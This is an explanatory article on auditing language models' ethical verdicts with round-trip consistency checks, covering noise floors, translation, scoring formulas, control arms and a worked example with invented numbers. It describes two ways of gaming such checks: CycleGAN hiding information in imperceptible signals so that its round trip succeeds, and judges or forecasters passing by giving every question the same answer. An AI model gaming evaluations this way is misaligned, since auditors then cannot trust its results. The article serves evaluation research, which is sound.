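# Round-trip consistency checks as a method for auditing the values of language models

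## What a round-trip check is and where it comes from

A round-trip consistency check applies a change to something, undoes the change, and compares the result with the starting point. Auditors can use it to study the values of language models. They ask a model an ethical question, change the question or its setting, reverse the change, and see whether the model still gives the same judgment. The method does not require anyone to know the right answer, which makes it useful in ethics, where many questions have no agreed answer.

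Suppose a user writes: "My friend has hidden part of her income from the tax office for two years. Should I report her?" The model advises against it. The auditor then has a program translate the question into German, which might produce "Meine Freundin verschweigt dem Finanzamt seit zwei Jahren einen Teil ihrer Einkünfte. Soll ich sie anzeigen?" A second program, which has not seen the original, might translate that back into English as "My girlfriend has been concealing part of her income from the tax office for two years. Should I report her to the police?" The auditor gives this version to the model in a fresh conversation and collects a second reply.

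The question's meaning shifted in two places during translation, because "Freundin" can mean either a female friend or a girlfriend, and "anzeigen" suggests a formal complaint to the authorities. Someone checking the translation would compare the two English questions and object to both changes, whereas someone auditing the model's values compares the two replies to see whether the advice is still not to report her.

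### Verdicts, flips and the noise floor

Two replies to the same question rarely match word for word, so the auditor reduces each one to a *verdict*, which is the judgment it expresses, such as yes or no, a rating, or an allocation of blame. This discards much of the reply's content, so "No, but tell her that you know" and "No, it is none of your business" count as the same verdict. The *pivot language* is the intermediate language in the round trip, here German. The *flip rate* is the share of questions whose verdict differs between two conditions. If 12 out of 100 questions get a different verdict after the round trip through German, the flip rate is 12 percent.

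That figure means little until the auditor knows how often the model changes its judgment when the same prompt is repeated. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, collected 129,156 judgments of moral conflicts from GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, all of which newer models have since overtaken. The models changed their judgments in 4 to 13 percent of cases when given exactly the same story again, a flip rate called the *noise floor*. Superficial edits to the stories gave a flip rate of 7.5 percent, which is mostly indistinguishable from repetition, but retelling the same events from another point of view gave 24.3 percent, which is above the noise floor.

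The floor, meaning how often a model changes its answer when the same prompt is repeated, differs a lot between models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) repeated identical prompts after a gap of days or weeks and found that Claude Haiku gave the same answer 97.5 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 98.8 percent, and a model labelled Luna only 85.6 percent. A flip rate of 12 percent after a round trip through German would therefore be striking for Sonnet but not for Luna, which changed 14.4 percent of its answers without any translation. Luna's average stance across all the items moved by just 0.001, so individual verdicts can change while the average stays nearly the same.

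The simplest reason identical prompts get different replies is sampling. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken*, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software converts the scores into probabilities and usually draws one token using a pseudo-random number. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one early draw can change the rest of the reply, and a reply that happens to open with "No" will usually go on to defend that answer.

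A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Replies still vary at temperature zero, even though the software always takes the top-scoring token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), they can change the chosen token when the two best candidates have nearly equal scores.

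One might expect a hard moral question to produce a near tie between "yes" and "no". This is consistent with Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's finding that instability was concentrated in the morally ambiguous cases.

Sometimes the prompt is not identical either. Hydari and Iqbal note that an application may add stored memories, retrieved documents and policy instructions to the user's words, and that the model version may change. If an auditor repeats a question in a chat app with memory switched on, the model is probably receiving a different prompt.

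### Where the loop comes from

The best-known scholarly source is the survey-research problem of how a psychologist who reads only English can trust a questionnaire in a Pacific language. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied a procedure in which one bilingual person translates the text and a second translates it back without seeing the original. The researcher then compares the two English versions. Brislin's paper brought the procedure to a wide audience, though he did not invent it, as Coulthard (2013) notes in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*. He had 94 bilingual students at the University of Guam, who between them spoke nine Austronesian languages and Korean, translate or back-translate six essays. He claimed only that two identical English versions "suggest" that the translation between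 them is equivalent.

Brislin therefore tried five tests of equivalence, some of which measured what people did with a text. In one, students followed instructions for assembling a picture from blue and green paper, colours for which Palauan has a single word. In another, he randomly assigned bilinguals to four groups and gave them a psychological questionnaire. One group answered in English, another in Chamorro, and the other two answered alternate questions in each language. If the two versions were equivalent, all four groups should show the same pattern of answers.

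Machine translation researchers adapted the loop from a check into a way to produce training data. Translation systems learn from pairs of matching sentences, which are expensive, while text in a single language is plentiful. *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data* (2015) describes taking real sentences in the target language, translating them automatically into the source language, and training on the artificial pairs. The paper also uses the term back-translation for this method, although the sentences are not translated back into the target language and compared with the originals.

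Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, closed the circle. One model translates a sentence *s* from language A into language B, giving an intermediate sentence *m*. A language model for B scores how natural *m* sounds, and a second translation model supplies the probability of recovering *s* from *m*. The training reward combines the two:

$$r = \alpha \cdot LM_B(m) + (1-\alpha)\cdot \log P(s \mid m)$$

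With α at 0.005, almost all the weight was on recovering the original. The gains were large when sentence pairs were scarce. In French-to-English translation, a standard system trained on a tenth of the 12 million available pairs scored 22.27 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations. The looped system started from the same tenth and scored 27.50, about the same as a standard system trained on all the pairs (27.49).

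The following year the loop reached computer vision. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, wanted to turn photographs of horses into zebras without any matching pairs to learn from. Their system, CycleGAN, trains one network G to turn horses into zebras and another, F, to turn zebras into horses. Further networks penalise output that does not look like the real thing. That penalty alone leaves too much freedom, since any convincing zebra would satisfy it, including one that has nothing to do with the horse in the input. The cycle-consistency loss ties the output to its source:

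$$\mathcal{L}_{cyc}(G,F) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\lVert F(G(x)) - x\rVert_1\big] + \mathbb{E}_y\big[\lVert G(F(y)) - y\rVert_1\big]$$

Here *x* is a horse picture and *y* a zebra picture. The first term is the sum of the absolute differences between the original horse picture and the one that comes back after passing through both networks, averaged over all horse pictures (𝔼 denotes the average). The second term is the same calculation starting from zebra pictures. The loss is zero if every picture comes back unchanged, but that does not guarantee that the intermediate pictures are sensible. Zhu and colleagues explain the idea with a sentence translated from English to French and back, and they cite Brislin.

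Researchers have since used round-trip checks to score language models when there is no reference answer. Allamanis, Panthaplackel and Yin (2024), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness*, have a model describe a piece of code in plain English, remove the code, and ask the model to write it again from the description. They took the idea from software testing, where compressing and then decompressing a file must return the same file. Their score is the average similarity between the original and the regenerated code over several attempts. For code, passing the original's unit tests is a good practical proxy for having the same meaning. Across seven models, the score correlated at 0.96 with the usual measure on HumanEval, a benchmark of short, hand-written programming problems.

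A control experiment replaced the description with an empty "TODO: Implement." note. The strongest model on HumanEval succeeded on 40.2 percent of round trips with the description, 30.4 percentage points more than with the empty note. This shows that the model was using the description and not simply guessing the code from its surroundings.

Later work uses round-trip checks to choose among a model's answers and to rank models. *CCQA* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) regenerates a question from each of a small model's candidate answers and picks the answer whose question is closest to the original. For a Llama model with three billion parameters, this barely raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, from 69.31 percent under simple majority voting to 69.60 percent. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses round-trip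 translation to rank models. Its ranking correlates at 0.94 with users' ratings, though over only six model variants.

### Testing the judge instead of the text

Nearly all of this work treats the quality of the back-translated text as evidence about the translator, whether a student in Guam or a neural network. An audit of values uses the same round trip to test how stable a model's verdicts are. Write T for translation into the pivot language, T′ for translation back, and J(x) for the verdict a model gives on question x. The classic check compares x with T′(T(x)), while the audit compares J(x) with J(T′(T(x))).

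Brislin's questionnaire experiment comes close to this, but it used the answers to test the text. Random assignment made his four groups comparable, so he could treat the respondents as fixed. The auditor would like to test the respondent instead, treating the text as fixed.

If a round trip through German turns "friend" into "girlfriend", that error helps evaluate the translator. In an audit of values, it complicates the comparison, because a model might reasonably give different advice about a partner. Allamanis and colleagues used the same model in both directions so that one model's poor descriptions of code would not count against another's coding. An auditor, however, has reason to use a separate system for translation, because the audited model's weak German could otherwise be mistaken for inconsistent ethical judgment.

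The change can enter at different points. The following names are labels for clarity here, not standard terms in the literature.

- In a *question round trip*, the question goes into the pivot language and back, and the model answers in the original language both times. The tax example is of this kind. Unless the model also does the translating, it never sees any German, so the check mainly measures sensitivity to whatever the journey did to the wording.
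- In an *answer round trip*, the model receives the German question and replies in German. The auditor brings that reply back into English and compares it with the reply to the English question. This does test whether the model judges differently in German. If the reply is a choice from fixed options, bringing it back is a matter of looking up the matching option.
- In a *context round trip*, the question stays as it was and the conversation around it changes. The user might add that the friend once cheated him too, then withdraw the remark and ask again.

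*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers across languages in the second of these ways. Each model responds to the 62 statements of the Political Compass, a questionnaire with official versions in several languages, one statement at a time and with no conversation history. The paper acknowledges that its main design cannot separate differences caused by the model from those caused by the questionnaire's translation.

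An auditor can withdraw a context in two ways. One is to delete the remark and start afresh, so that the model receives exactly the original prompt and any flip in its answer is noise. The other is to leave the remark in the conversation and have the user add "forget I said that". Only this second version can reveal a lasting effect, because the remark is still in the model's input and may still influence the answer. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measures the effect of adding a context, which is the outward half of the round trip, and the noise. One short added cue shifted the models' rates of choosing an option by an average of 12.3 to 17.7 percentage points on three benchmarks, while repeating the unaltered prompts shifted them by 1.1 to 2.5.

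The same scheme covers changes of format. The auditor can ask "Should I leave her unreported?" and swap yes and no in the reply, which undoes the change exactly. The auditor can also ask for a rating from one to five and convert it back into yes or no, but this conversion is inexact because a three has no obvious counterpart. The change of narrator that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested is the first half of a round trip. To complete it, someone would have to rewrite each retold story in its original voice and ask for a verdict again. If a verdict flipped when the narrator changed and flipped back when the original voice was restored, that would suggest the narration was responsible. If it stayed flipped, that would suggest the rewriting had lost or added something, or that the flip was noise.

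## How a round trip is scored and what a pass or a failure implies

The comparison of verdicts works for any change, not only for translation. Call the outward change F, the return B and the audited model the judge, J. A question round trip then compares

$$J(x)\quad\text{with}\quad J(B(F(x))).$$

An answer round trip compares J(x) with B(J(F(x))), because the judge J responds to F(x) before B maps the response back. The formulas differ only in where J is applied, but that determines what we can conclude from a perfect match.

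Suppose F encrypts the question and B decrypts it, so that B(F(x)) is exactly x. A judge that keeps no memory of the first session receives the same prompt twice, and its verdicts can differ only through sampling noise. The check therefore measures only the noise floor. Translation sometimes has the same result. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, nine of the 62 English statements came back unchanged from a trip through German, so the round trip only repeated the original prompt for those nine.

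An exact return helps in an answer round trip. For example, when the auditor reverses a question and then swaps yes and no in the reply, the swap adds no error, so any disagreement beyond noise comes from the judge.

A question round trip, by contrast, is informative only when the wording changes and the meaning does not. In their survey *Consistency in Language Models*, Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) call the property being tested semantic consistency, meaning that f(X) = f(Y) whenever X and Y mean the same thing. They also report that researchers have not agreed on a general definition of consistency, so two papers that use the word may be measuring different things.

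### Comparing whole distributions of answers

One verdict from each side is a crude summary. The same judge might answer yes nine times out of ten in English and seven times out of ten in German. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, define consistency over the whole spread of answers. Take an English prompt x₁. The model's direct replies follow one probability distribution. Translating the prompt into German, letting the model reply in German and translating the reply into English produces another. The model is consistent on that prompt if the two lie close enough together:

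$$D_f\Big(\pi_1(\cdot\mid x_1)\;\Big\|\;(\tau_2^1\,\sharp\,\pi_2\,\sharp\,\tau_1^2)^{T_1}(\cdot\mid x_1)\Big)\le\varepsilon$$

- π₁(· | x₁) is the probability that the model gives to each possible English reply, and π₂ does the same for German. In practice a single model plays both parts.
- τ₁² translates from language 1 into language 2, and τ₂¹ translates back. Either may be random, with several possible translations for one sentence.
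- ♯ chains the steps, which run from right to left, and adds up the probabilities of all the routes that end in the same English reply.
- D_f is an f-divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is zero when they are identical. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of π(y) log(π(y)/ν(y)) over all replies y, where π and ν are the two distributions.
- ε is the tolerance, which the auditor sets.
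- T₁ is a temperature, which can be any positive number.

A mirror-image condition starts from a German prompt.

The temperature T₁ works the opposite way from a chatbot's temperature setting. It raises every probability to the power T₁ and rescales the results to sum to one, so a value above 1 makes the distribution sharper. Liu and colleagues include it because the round trip combines three random steps and usually spreads its answers more widely than direct questioning does. They require only that some temperature brings the two distributions within ε of each other.

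Adjusting the temperature makes the test lenient for yes-or-no verdicts. Suppose the judge says yes with probability 0.9 directly and 0.7 via German. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.12, but a temperature of 2.59 turns 0.7 into 0.9 and reduces the divergence to zero. If the auditor may choose a new temperature for every question, any two probabilities on the same side of one half will pass. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3 will fail, because no positive temperature raises 0.3 above one half, and the divergence stays above 0.36. Liu and colleagues describe the adjustment as one per language, and holding a single value fixed across all questions would be stricter. An auditor who cares how firmly the model holds a view, and not only which view it holds, should set T₁ to 1.

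A round-trip check should not require whole sentences to have equal probabilities. Liu and colleagues report that a version of Google's Gemma 3 gave "Paris." a probability of 0.8991 as the continuation of "The capital of France is", but only 0.1283 as the continuation of the German sentence. Differences in vocabulary and in how the software splits text into tokens can produce such a gap without any disagreement about France. Reducing replies to verdicts removes much of this problem, because every way of saying yes then counts as yes.

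The paper also proves that a model has a divergence of exactly zero if it reaches the theoretical optimum of the paper's training objective, two weights in that objective multiply to one, and the translators are invertible. The practical version of the training raised measured consistency, but not to perfection. Translators are invertible if every sentence has exactly one counterpart in the other language, so that translating there and back always recovers the original. Real translators do not satisfy this, as "Freundin" in the tax example showed. The definition of divergence still applies without invertible translators, but the divergence then includes whatever the translators lost, so a failure may come from the translators rather than the model.

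Computing the divergence requires a sum over every possible reply, so Liu and colleagues used a substitute in their experiments called RankC, which compares how the model ranks a fixed list of candidate answers in each language. An audit with two possible verdicts has only two terms to sum, so an auditor can estimate the distributions directly by questioning the model repeatedly.

### Subtracting chance

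Suppose the judge says yes with probability p to the original question and with probability q to the returned one. The auditor asks each once, in separate sessions. The verdicts disagree if the first is yes and the second no, or the reverse, so the expected flip rate is

$$p(1-q)+q(1-p).$$

Asking the original twice gives a disagreement with probability 2p(1−p), and asking the returned version twice gives one with probability 2q(1−q). These are the two noise floors, and their average is p(1−p) + q(1−q). The *excess disagreement* is the flip rate minus that average:

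$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)-p(1-p)-q(1-q)=p^2-2pq+q^2=(p-q)^2.$$

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.7, the flip rate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The noise floors are 0.18 and 0.42, with an average of 0.30, which leaves an excess of 0.04. An auditor who attributed the entire 34 percent flip rate to translation would therefore be wrong about most of it. With p = q = 0.5, half of the verdicts flip, but the excess is zero because the judge was equally likely to give either verdict before and after the round trip.

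An auditor who measures only one of the two floors can get the excess wrong. In the first example, repeating only the original question would mean subtracting 0.18 and reporting an excess of 0.16, four times the correct value. With 0.7 for the original and 0.9 for the returned version, the same shortcut would give 0.34 − 0.42 = −0.08, but an amount of change can't be negative. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) repeated only the original prompts. On one task, GPT-5 gave the same answer to 93.7 percent of repeated prompts and to 85.7 percent of prompts with an equivalent presentation. The paper acknowledges that this difference does not isolate the effect of presentation, since the model may be less certain under one presentation than the other, and that repeating both would have been better.

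The comparison must also use equal numbers of calls, because four answers have more chances to differ than two. A judge with p = 0.5 gives differing verdicts 87.5 percent of the time over four draws, but 50 percent of the time over two. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) put multiple-choice questions to three commercial models with the options in four different orders. It therefore compared pairs of reordered calls with pairs of repeated calls, and found that for two of the three models, reordering the options changed answers about as often as repeating the question.

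The excess is the square of the shift, so small shifts add little to it. A move from 0.6 to 0.5 adds only 0.01. Squaring also removes the direction of the shift. An average excess of 0.04 across 100 questions could mean that every question shifted by 20 percentage points, or that four questions reversed completely and the other 96 did not move. Only asking each question repeatedly can distinguish these two very different findings.

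The auditor has to calculate a noise floor for each question before averaging. A judge that always answers yes to half the questions and no to the rest has an average yes rate of 0.5, but its noise floor is zero because its answer to each question never changes. Real judges also vary from question to question. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two responses, and the flip rates it lists for individual questions range from 0 to 46 percent.

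An auditor who sets the sampling temperature to zero still has to do this work, since the judges in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) changed their verdicts on between 0.13 and 10 percent of items even at that setting. Temperature zero also changes what the audit measures. A drop in the model's underlying preference for yes from 51 to 49 percent reverses the verdict, but a drop from 95 to 55 percent doesn't change it. Novikova and colleagues point out that high temperatures make the model pick words it would normally avoid and can exaggerate its inconsistency. The sensible choice is probably the temperature that the model's users get.

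With more than two possible verdicts, the excess is half the sum of the squared differences in the probability of each verdict. With only two, this equals half the squared energy distance between the distributions, with yes coded as 1 and no as 0. A third verdict such as "it depends" should be counted separately. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which judged changes of instruction by their excess over ordinary rerun disagreement, found that most changes in the judge's outcomes were moves into or out of a tie, and few were direct reversals. An ethical audit that treats a change from "yes" to "it depends" the same as a change from "yes" to "no" would make the model look more contradictory than it is.

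### Passing for the wrong reasons

A low excess does not always mean that the judge is stable. One possibility is that errors on the way out and on the way back cancel. Moriakov, Adler and Teuwen (2020), in *Kernel of CycleGAN as a Principle homogeneous space*, proved that this can happen without leaving any trace in the loop. Take a perfect pair of image translators G and F, where here F is the return. Let φ be a scrambling of the source pictures that can be undone and that leaves the overall mix of pictures as it was. Scramble before G and unscramble after F, and the new pair scores perfectly too:

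$$(\varphi^{-1}\circ F)\circ(G\circ\varphi)=\varphi^{-1}\circ\varphi=\text{identity}.$$

Every horse still returns as itself, but it is now first turned into the zebra that belonged to another horse. Moriakov and colleagues also showed this in practice by training networks that learned such scramblings.

The equivalent in language would be a pair of translators that both confuse "borrow" with "steal". The first turns "May I borrow my neighbour's ladder without asking?" into a German question about stealing, and the second turns that back into the original English. This does little harm in a question round trip, because the judge sees only the English, though it means the judge gets the same question twice. In an answer round trip, the judge answers the German question about stealing, and an auditor who checked the German by translating it back would have thought it was sound.

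The intermediate output can also carry information that a viewer cannot see. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained CycleGAN, an image-translation system, to convert aerial photographs into street maps and back, using about 1,000 of each. The photographs came back nearly perfect, which was suspicious because many different photographs correspond to the same map. For example, a pattern of black dots on one white roof reappeared exactly, although that part of the map looked solid grey and should not have contained enough information to restore them.

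When the researchers amplified the contrast, they found a faint, fine-grained signal in areas of the map that looked blank. Adding random noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to the maps, too little to notice, did close to the maximum damage to the reconstruction, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed it. Training had rewarded the first network when the photograph could be recovered from its map, so the network had learned to encode the photograph's details in a signal too faint to see.

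Later attempts to stop this had mixed results. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) tried flipping, recolouring and distorting the intermediate picture, but the network still hid information in it. Adding noise helped somewhat but left the pictures short of detail. *Focus on Content not Noise* (2023) put a filter between the two networks to remove fine-grained signals, which improved results when the generated pictures were later used to pick out cell nuclei in microscope images.

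With text, the original can reach the return step in cruder ways. Allamanis and colleagues note that a model asked to describe code could instead recite it, leaving the return step only to copy it. They think this is unlikely with ordinary training but possible if a model is trained on the round-trip score itself. In a translation audit, the translator might leave an English phrase in brackets, or the return translator might work in the same chat session and still see the original. As a precaution, the auditor can pass only the German text to a separate system in a fresh session. A stronger precaution, analogous to Chu's noise, is to have someone reword the German before it is translated back.

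The easiest way to pass is to give every question the same answer. A judge that always says yes, or always replies "it depends on your values", has a flip rate and a noise floor of zero, even though its answers don't depend on the ethics of the case. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) point out in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* that a forecasting model can pass in a similar way. If it gives every event a 50 percent chance, it passes the check for paraphrase, and also the check for negation, because the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100 percent.

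Paleka and colleagues could compare consistency with accuracy because the outcomes of the events in their questions were known. Of their checks, the paraphrase check most resembles a question round trip. Across the forecasters they tested, inconsistency under paraphrase correlated with forecasting error at 0.57 on questions from prediction markets but at only 0.13 on questions generated from news articles. Inconsistency on a check of conditional probabilities correlated more strongly with error, at 0.92 and 0.71 respectively. They also built a forecaster that adjusts its probabilities to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks it was adjusting for, but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate. So a good score on one kind of check can result from tuning for that check.

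### Control arms

The opposite mistake is a false failure, in which a flip is wrongly blamed on a stable judge. The usual cause is lost meaning, as when the friend becomes a girlfriend. A program that misreads a long, qualified reply as a yes would also cause one. To help catch lost meaning, people can read each original next to its returned version and mark any difference that could matter morally. They should do this before anyone looks at the judge's answers, because readers who know where the flips are will be tempted to find changes of meaning there.

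The remaining protection comes from extra conditions, or control arms, that each change one thing.

An *exact repeat* of both versions supplies the noise floors.

A *paraphrase control* rewords the original in English. If paraphrases produce as much excess disagreement as the trip through German, the disagreement comes mostly from the judge's sensitivity to wording. The comparison is fair only if the paraphrases differ from the original about as much as the returned translations do, since a paraphrase that changed only a comma would make any translation look bad by comparison.

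A *second translator*, or a second pivot language, shows whether a result depends on one system's tendencies. If the same questions flip with both translators, the questions are probably fragile, but if different questions flip, each translator may have made its own errors. A second translator also gives some protection against cancelling errors, particularly if one system does the outward leg and the other the return, because two separately built systems are less likely to make the same mistakes.

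A *relevant-fact change* detects a judge that answers yes to everything. The auditor changes a fact that should reverse the verdict. In the tax example, the friend might have hidden no income and only filed a form late. In the ladder example, the neighbour might have already said that anyone may use it. The auditor should record the expected direction of the flip beforehand, because a judge that flips at random would otherwise get credit for sensitivity.

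### A small audit with invented numbers

In an example with invented figures, an auditor translates 200 yes-or-no ethical questions into German and back, then gives the judge the original and returned versions twice each, in four separate sessions. The flip rate, averaged over the four ways of pairing an original verdict with a returned one, is 17.5 percent. The two noise floors average 10 percent, so the excess is 7.5 percentage points.

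Readers who have not seen the verdicts then sort the questions by how translation changed them. Twenty came back word for word, and their flip rate is 10 percent, with zero excess, as expected for identical text. Thirty changed in meaning, and their flip rate is 40 percent, an excess of 30 points. The other 150 have new wording but the same meaning. Only these test the judge, and their excess is 4 points. The thirty faulty translations, 15 percent of the questions, account for more than half of the excess measured across all the questions.

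The auditor runs the remaining arms on the 150 good questions:

| Version compared with the original | Flip rate | Average noise floor | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned from German, first translator | 14% | 10% | 4 points |
| Returned from German, second translator | 15% | 10% | 5 points |
| English paraphrase | 13% | 10% | 3 points |
| One morally relevant fact changed | 61% | 9% | 52 points |

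Each question's four verdicts, two per version, determine how much it contributes to the excess. A question counts as 1 if both verdicts on the original are yes and both on the returned version are no, or vice versa. It counts as −½ if each version gets one yes and one no, because verdicts on the same version then disagree more often than verdicts on different versions. Every other pattern counts as zero. In the first row, seven questions reversed completely and two split on both versions, so the excess is (7 − 1)/150, or 4 percent.

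Seven clean reversals would be unlikely by chance. Nine questions each received two yeses and two noes across the original and returned wordings. If the returned wording made no difference, chance alone decided which two of the four answers went to the original. Two of the six possible pairs produce a clean reversal, so the auditor should expect about three reversals among nine questions. The probability of seven or more is 0.8 percent. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses the same logic on a larger scale to test whether an online service is running the model it advertises. It measures the distance between two sets of replies, shuffles replies between the sets many times, and checks how often the shuffled sets are as far apart as the real ones.

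The judge reacts to rewording, but the size of the effect is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval for the excess of about half a point to seven and a half points. There is no good evidence that German is responsible, since the gap between 4 points for translation and 3 for paraphrase amounts to one and a half questions. The fact-change arm rules out the possibility that the judge ignores what it reads. The auditor would still want to look at the questions where the verdict did not change, because some may involve a fact that mattered less than the auditor assumed.

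Without the controls, the headline would have been that translation changes the model's ethical judgment on 17.5 percent of questions.

### What a contradiction proves

This audit did not require the auditor to know which verdicts were right. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains why contradictions can still reveal errors. Under a consistency rule, if some relation P holds between the questions, then some relation Q must hold between the true answers. If the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is false, though the rule does not reveal which.

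In one test, Fluri and colleagues used Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the position cannot change who is winning, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 such positions, the ratings of the original and transformed versions differed by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent of cases. No human could have said what the correct ratings were, but in each of those cases the program must have been badly wrong about at least one version.

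When two verdicts on the same yes-or-no question contradict each other and only one answer can be right, exactly one verdict is wrong. The share of wrong verdicts is therefore at least half the flip rate. In the invented audit, the flip rate on the 150 good questions was 14 percent, so at least 7 percent of the verdicts on them were wrong.

This calculation uses the full flip rate because the question is whether anyone should rely on the judge. Subtracting the noise floor is right for testing whether the round trip caused the disagreement, but here it would hide contradictions caused by randomness. A judge with p = q = 0.5 has no excess disagreement, yet it gives contradictory advice to half of all pairs of people who ask it the same thing. Fluri and colleagues say that a model which often contradicts itself through randomness alone should not be trusted with high-stakes decisions, and they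 suggest averaging several answers to reduce the problem. When they asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 identical forecasting questions four times, randomness accounted for less than 20 percent of the serious violations under paraphrase.

A contradiction proves that the model made an error, but a consistent model can still be wrong, and a search may miss contradictions that exist. Fluri and colleagues tested a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. When they paraphrased a random fact in the case, the model rarely changed its prediction. When they paraphrased the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" predictions flipped. A round trip through German changes wording without regard to how much it affects the model's answer, so it resembles the weaker, random search.

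Fluri and colleagues assume that the ground truth exists even when it is unknown. A chess position, for example, has a true value whether or not anyone can calculate it. Applying the argument to values requires the extra premise that moral questions also have true answers. Many philosophers accept this premise, but many do not, and auditors have to work while the question is unsettled.

A standard, such as the written policy of the company that built the model, can take the place of truth. If the policy assigns exactly one verdict to each question, based only on the question's meaning, then at least one of two contradictory verdicts departs from the policy. Either condition can fail. A policy might accept either reporting the friend or staying silent, in which case neither verdict is an error. It might also allow the answer to depend on the asker's language, although that objection applies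 more to answer round trips than to question round trips, where the judge reads the same language both times.

Some rules require fewer assumptions. Fluri and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 criminal suspects and asked whether each should get bail. They then made the records better or worse, for instance by changing a misdemeanour to a felony. In 78 cases the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one. To see that something has gone wrong in those cases, we need only assume that a worse record should not help the suspect. We don't need to know who deserves bail, or even believe that each case has a single right answer. An ethical audit can use the same kind of rule in its fact-change arm, by adding a detail that makes an act worse and checking that the judge does not become more approving.

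## How much meaning survives translation away and back

A question round trip depends on translation preserving the question's meaning. Translation researchers have argued for two decades about how often it does and whether someone who sees only the returned text can tell. They mostly wanted to grade translators, so auditors need some care in applying their results.

In *Round-Trip Translation*, Somers (2005) doubted that a round trip is a good test of translation quality. For example, the idiom "tit for tat" becomes nonsense in most languages when translated word for word, but translating it back the same way gives "tit for tat" again. A reader who checks only the English would approve a translation that no foreign reader could understand. A poor translation back can also make a good translation look bad. Somers found almost no correlation between the BLEU scores of outward translations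 and those of full round trips, as Oksanen (2026) recounts in *INVAR-Agri*.

Later work partly rehabilitated the method. Zhuo, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Round-Trip Translation for Machine Translation Evaluation*, blamed much of the poor correlation on copying. The statistical systems of Somers's day could leave an English word untranslated, so it came back unchanged and scored perfectly. Skorobogat and colleagues say that modern neural systems no longer have this flaw. BLEU was also a problem because it counts shared words, which penalises good paraphrases. Moon, Cho and Park (2020), in *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation*, instead compared the texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns to texts so that those with similar meanings get similar numbers.

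Oksanen notes that even with such measures, round-trip scores agree well with human ratings of whole translation systems but only weakly with ratings of single sentences. Some sentences score too high and others too low, but these errors average out over thousands of sentences. An auditor can therefore use round-trip scores to choose a translator, but they are poor evidence that a particular question kept its meaning. The weak sentence-level agreement matters most for an audit because verdicts flip on individual questions.

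### A relay through four languages

Lost in Translation, by Skorobogat and colleagues, is a deliberately difficult benchmark of 200 English passages. Some are academic abstracts, some are informal writing full of slang, and most test pragmatics, which is what a speaker conveys beyond the literal words. A model translates each passage through four languages in a row, for example Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Russian, and then back into English. The benchmark uses eight such sequences, for a total of 1,600 round trips.

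Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compares the returned English with the original and deducts 1 point for slight awkwardness, 5 for an error that alters the meaning, and 25 for a critical error such as invented content. A passage needs at least 80 points to pass. If the count starts from 100, as is usual, a passage with four errors that alter its meaning still passes. That threshold may be fine for ranking translators, but it is much too lenient for an ethical question, where turning a friend into a girlfriend counts as only one error.

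The results depend heavily on the languages. The best of the 22 model variants, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 97.0 percent of the time on the three sequences of high-resource languages, meaning those with plenty of text to train on. On the two low-resource sequences, which include Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani, it passed 59.2 percent of the time. The runner-up passed 32.0 percent of the time, and sixteen variants passed less than 10 percent. Errors build up over four translations, so translating into just one of these languages and back would probably do less damage.

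Informal writing had the lowest average pass rate of any category, 30.8 percent, against 61.5 percent for passages that test literal meaning. This is a problem for auditors, since people usually ask for personal advice in informal language.

The correlation of 0.94 with users' ratings comes from an easier test, in which the six model variants sent the passages through one language at a time. With only six variants, that correlation means the two rankings differ only in the order of one adjacent pair. It also compares whole systems, and round-trip scores were already known to work at that level.

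### Errors that disappear on the way back

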